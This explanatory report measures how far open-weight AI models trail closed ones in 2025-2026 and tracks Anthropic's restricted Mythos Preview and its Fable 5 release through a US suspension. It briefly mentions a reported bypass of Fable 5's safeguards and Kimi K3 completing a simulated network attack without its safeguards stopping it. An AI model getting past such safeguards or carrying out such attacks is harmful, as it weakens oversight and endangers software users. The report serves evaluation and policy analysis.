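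Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks people overrate distillation as a cause of Chinese progress. Developers now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning in "environments", which are practice tasks with automatic checks, such as a broken program to repair. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments. According to Lambert, trailing developers, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If he is right, blocking suspicious accounts would slow the trailing developers less than American companies hope, because these developers can buy much of what they need.

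### Why the estimates run from two months to ten

Several groups now measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Their estimates differ partly because they use different tests and averaging methods.

In October 2025 Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to reach each score after closed models did. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch's headline figure was three. The lag varied widely over time. GPT-4 stayed ahead of open-weight models for about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 the lag disappeared for a while because Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on the index.

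Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate put open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones. For each day of the year, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It treated the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

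How far Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 lagged depends on the rule used. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind under the strict rule. But its score was uncertain by several points, so the lenient rule could count the two models as equal. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months in October to four in May, but this is weak evidence that the lag grew, because Epoch AI had changed both the period and the method.

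The choice of tests matters even more. In 2026, open-weight models reached a given score four to six months after closed ones across nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months after across eight benchmarks with private questions. These figures measure the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold, usually set at every 5% of the score, to when an open-weight model passed the same threshold.

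The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train harder for the public tests, or let some of the questions into their training text. Lambert suspects that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to be seen as close behind the leaders, though he also calls their models "genuinely strong". The private figure may be somewhat too high, because people who run private tests often use an outside company's servers for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a score. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one of the private mathematics tests. Still, private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will perform on tasks it was not trained for.

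On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Cloutier's group reports the opposite trend, with open-weight models taking about half as long to catch up in each new "era" of language models. In the latest era, which began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to catch up. The group measured only how long the first important model of each era stayed ahead, so it has just three cases, and it chose the models itself. If the latest era is counted from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up took six months, and the times fit a pattern of halving much less closely.

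The lag also depends on the skill. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of whether a model can follow photographs of furniture being assembled. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on computer security.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag between open and closed models varied with the type of security task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the older GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, it was nearly seven months behind. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of security task a model could complete was doubling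 every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks only about a third to a half as long as the leading models can.

Raschka's figures are the shortest because he measures each open-weight model's lag on the day its weights come out. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on 1 September. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

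Raschka measures the lag when it is shortest, while Epoch AI's newer method also averages over the wait for the next open-weight model. This explains much of the difference between Raschka's estimate and Epoch AI's four months. If the next open-weight model takes 150 days to appear, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag will rise from 64 days to 214 and average 139 days, or about four and a half months.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
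|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | Various skills | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | Various skills | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
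| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

Raschka's figure is the most useful for someone choosing a model to download today. For preparing for dangerous abilities to spread, the security figures are more useful, though the next model may not follow the average.

### Who supplies open-weight models, and who uses them

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. The main ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which was called Zhipu AI when it helped Tsinghua University build GLM-130B in 2022. The best American open-weight model in early December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, released two days before Raschka's comparison. Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and about six months behind the first closed model to reach its score. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, one of its first two downloadable language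 models since GPT-2, and Google still publishes its Gemma models. Meta, which had done the most to start the practice of releasing model weights, offered its 2026 flagship only through an API.

The supply of freely available models depends on a few companies continuing to release them. Alibaba, for instance, publishes many of its Qwen models but has sold access to the large Qwen3-Max only through an API since September 2025.

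According to Cloutier and colleagues, hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. They are also cheap. AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare pairs of models on security tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28.

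Lambert says many companies would love to switch to a far cheaper open-weight model that does the same work. Airbnb, for example, said in October 2025 that it was using Alibaba's Qwen.

The risk of relying on a foreign developer's model depends on how a company runs it. AISI points out that a model run on the company's own servers sends no data back to the developer. Hidden faults in the weights could still do damage, however. A company that has fine-tuned a model and built products around it would also struggle to replace it, while one that only sends requests to a rented model can change supplier quickly.

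### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. It gave the model to selected organisations to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

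The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which it would sell access to the restricted model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. People had to check the reports, tell the developers and distribute the repairs, and this now took longer than finding the flaws.

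A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first widely available model of this class (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Programs called classifiers monitored its use and blocked dangerous requests. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had no such classifiers. Anthropic did not disclose the models' size, design or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

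Fable 5 had been public for three days when, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, including access by its own foreign employees. The company shut the models down for everyone to comply. This was the first time in this history that a government had taken a leading model off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives only the company's side. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said this had produced only minor findings that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could match. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to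 vetted partners.

### How soon others matched it

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it chose to hold back. AISI named the two models together as responsible for some of the largest jumps in attacking ability it had ever measured. That is good evidence that their abilities were similar, though not that they were equal. The two companies reached this level at nearly the same time, and OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, because 16 days is far too short to train such a model.

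Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In July the British government's UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well behind the best closed models. Given 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, the best closed models achieved full control of the target for 20 on average, and Kimi K3 for none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it.

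In December 2026 AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, about five months after Mythos 5 and 211 days after Mythos Preview. AISI did not compare Kimi with Mythos Preview in these tests. But if Mythos 5 was at least as good as its predecessor, anyone could download a model like Mythos Preview within seven months of Preview's announcement.

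How long Fable 5's lead in general ability lasted depends on the index. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier's group chose, and Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, seven weeks after Fable 5's release. On the index Raschka uses, Kimi K3 scored below Fable 5, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by November.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-2

Anthropic's decision resembles OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2. Each company announced a model, described its dangers, gave it to a few outsiders and faced suspicion that its warnings were also advertising.

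| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Attacks on software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Samples of its writing | Thousands of real flaws |
| Early access | Four universities | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
| Public release | Full weights after 264 days | A safeguarded model of its class after 63 days, without weights |
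| Similar model from a rival | About three and a half months | 16 days |
| Similar downloadable model | 189 days | About 211 days, judging by security tests |

The case for withholding Mythos Preview was much stronger than the case for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could write plausible articles, but nobody could say how many people would be fooled. A reported software flaw can be tested, and the software's developers confirmed several of Anthropic's reports by repairing the flaws. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the restriction on the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

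OpenAI wanted time to watch for misuse and to set a precedent, but readers could do little in nine months to protect themselves against machine-written text. Anthropic's delay gave software companies months to repair flaws while they had Mythos Preview and most attackers did not. The repairs last even after others have equally good models, so the delay may have been worthwhile even though GPT-5.5 arrived so soon, provided that the companies used the time.

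The waits for a downloadable equivalent are similar, even though building one had become far more expensive. Two master's students copied GPT-2 with donated chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, took 9.7E+24 FLOP to train, nearly 4,000 times as much as GPT-2. At the rental price Cottier used for 2022, that would cost about $25 million even if the chips always ran at top speed. Newer chips are cheaper to use, but the training would still cost more than any student could afford. In 2019 the cost of computing would have protected such a model for years. By 2026 several companies could pay for the training and were willing to give away the result, so that cost protected Anthropic much less than it had protected GPT-3.

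In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards; Moonshot did so in five months.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these measurements start when the public first hears of a closed model or can use it, but companies have their models earlier. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier's group assumes for the sake of argument, it took another 114 days to release Fable 5. Measured from mid-February, the wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights was over eight and a half months instead of seven.

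The correction also applies to the followers. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before publishing the weights, and must have finished training it even earlier. The gap between when Anthropic and Moonshot finished training could therefore be shorter than eight and a half months. Eight and a half months is still the right figure for people outside both companies, who can only use what Moonshot publishes.

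The comparison leaves out models that developers never release. Epoch AI lists this as one reason its estimate may be too low, since the leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The records behind Epoch AI's estimate include one such system, AI Co-Mathematician, which Google DeepMind described in May 2026 without releasing it. It has no score on the index. Mythos Preview was also kept from the public at first. Anthropic and many of its partners had been using it for several weeks before the public announcement.

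Outsiders cannot test models they do not know about, so they may underestimate the leaders' progress, as forecasters did while DeepMind kept Gopher secret. If companies keep their best models to themselves, open-weight developers may appear to be catching up when they are falling further behind.
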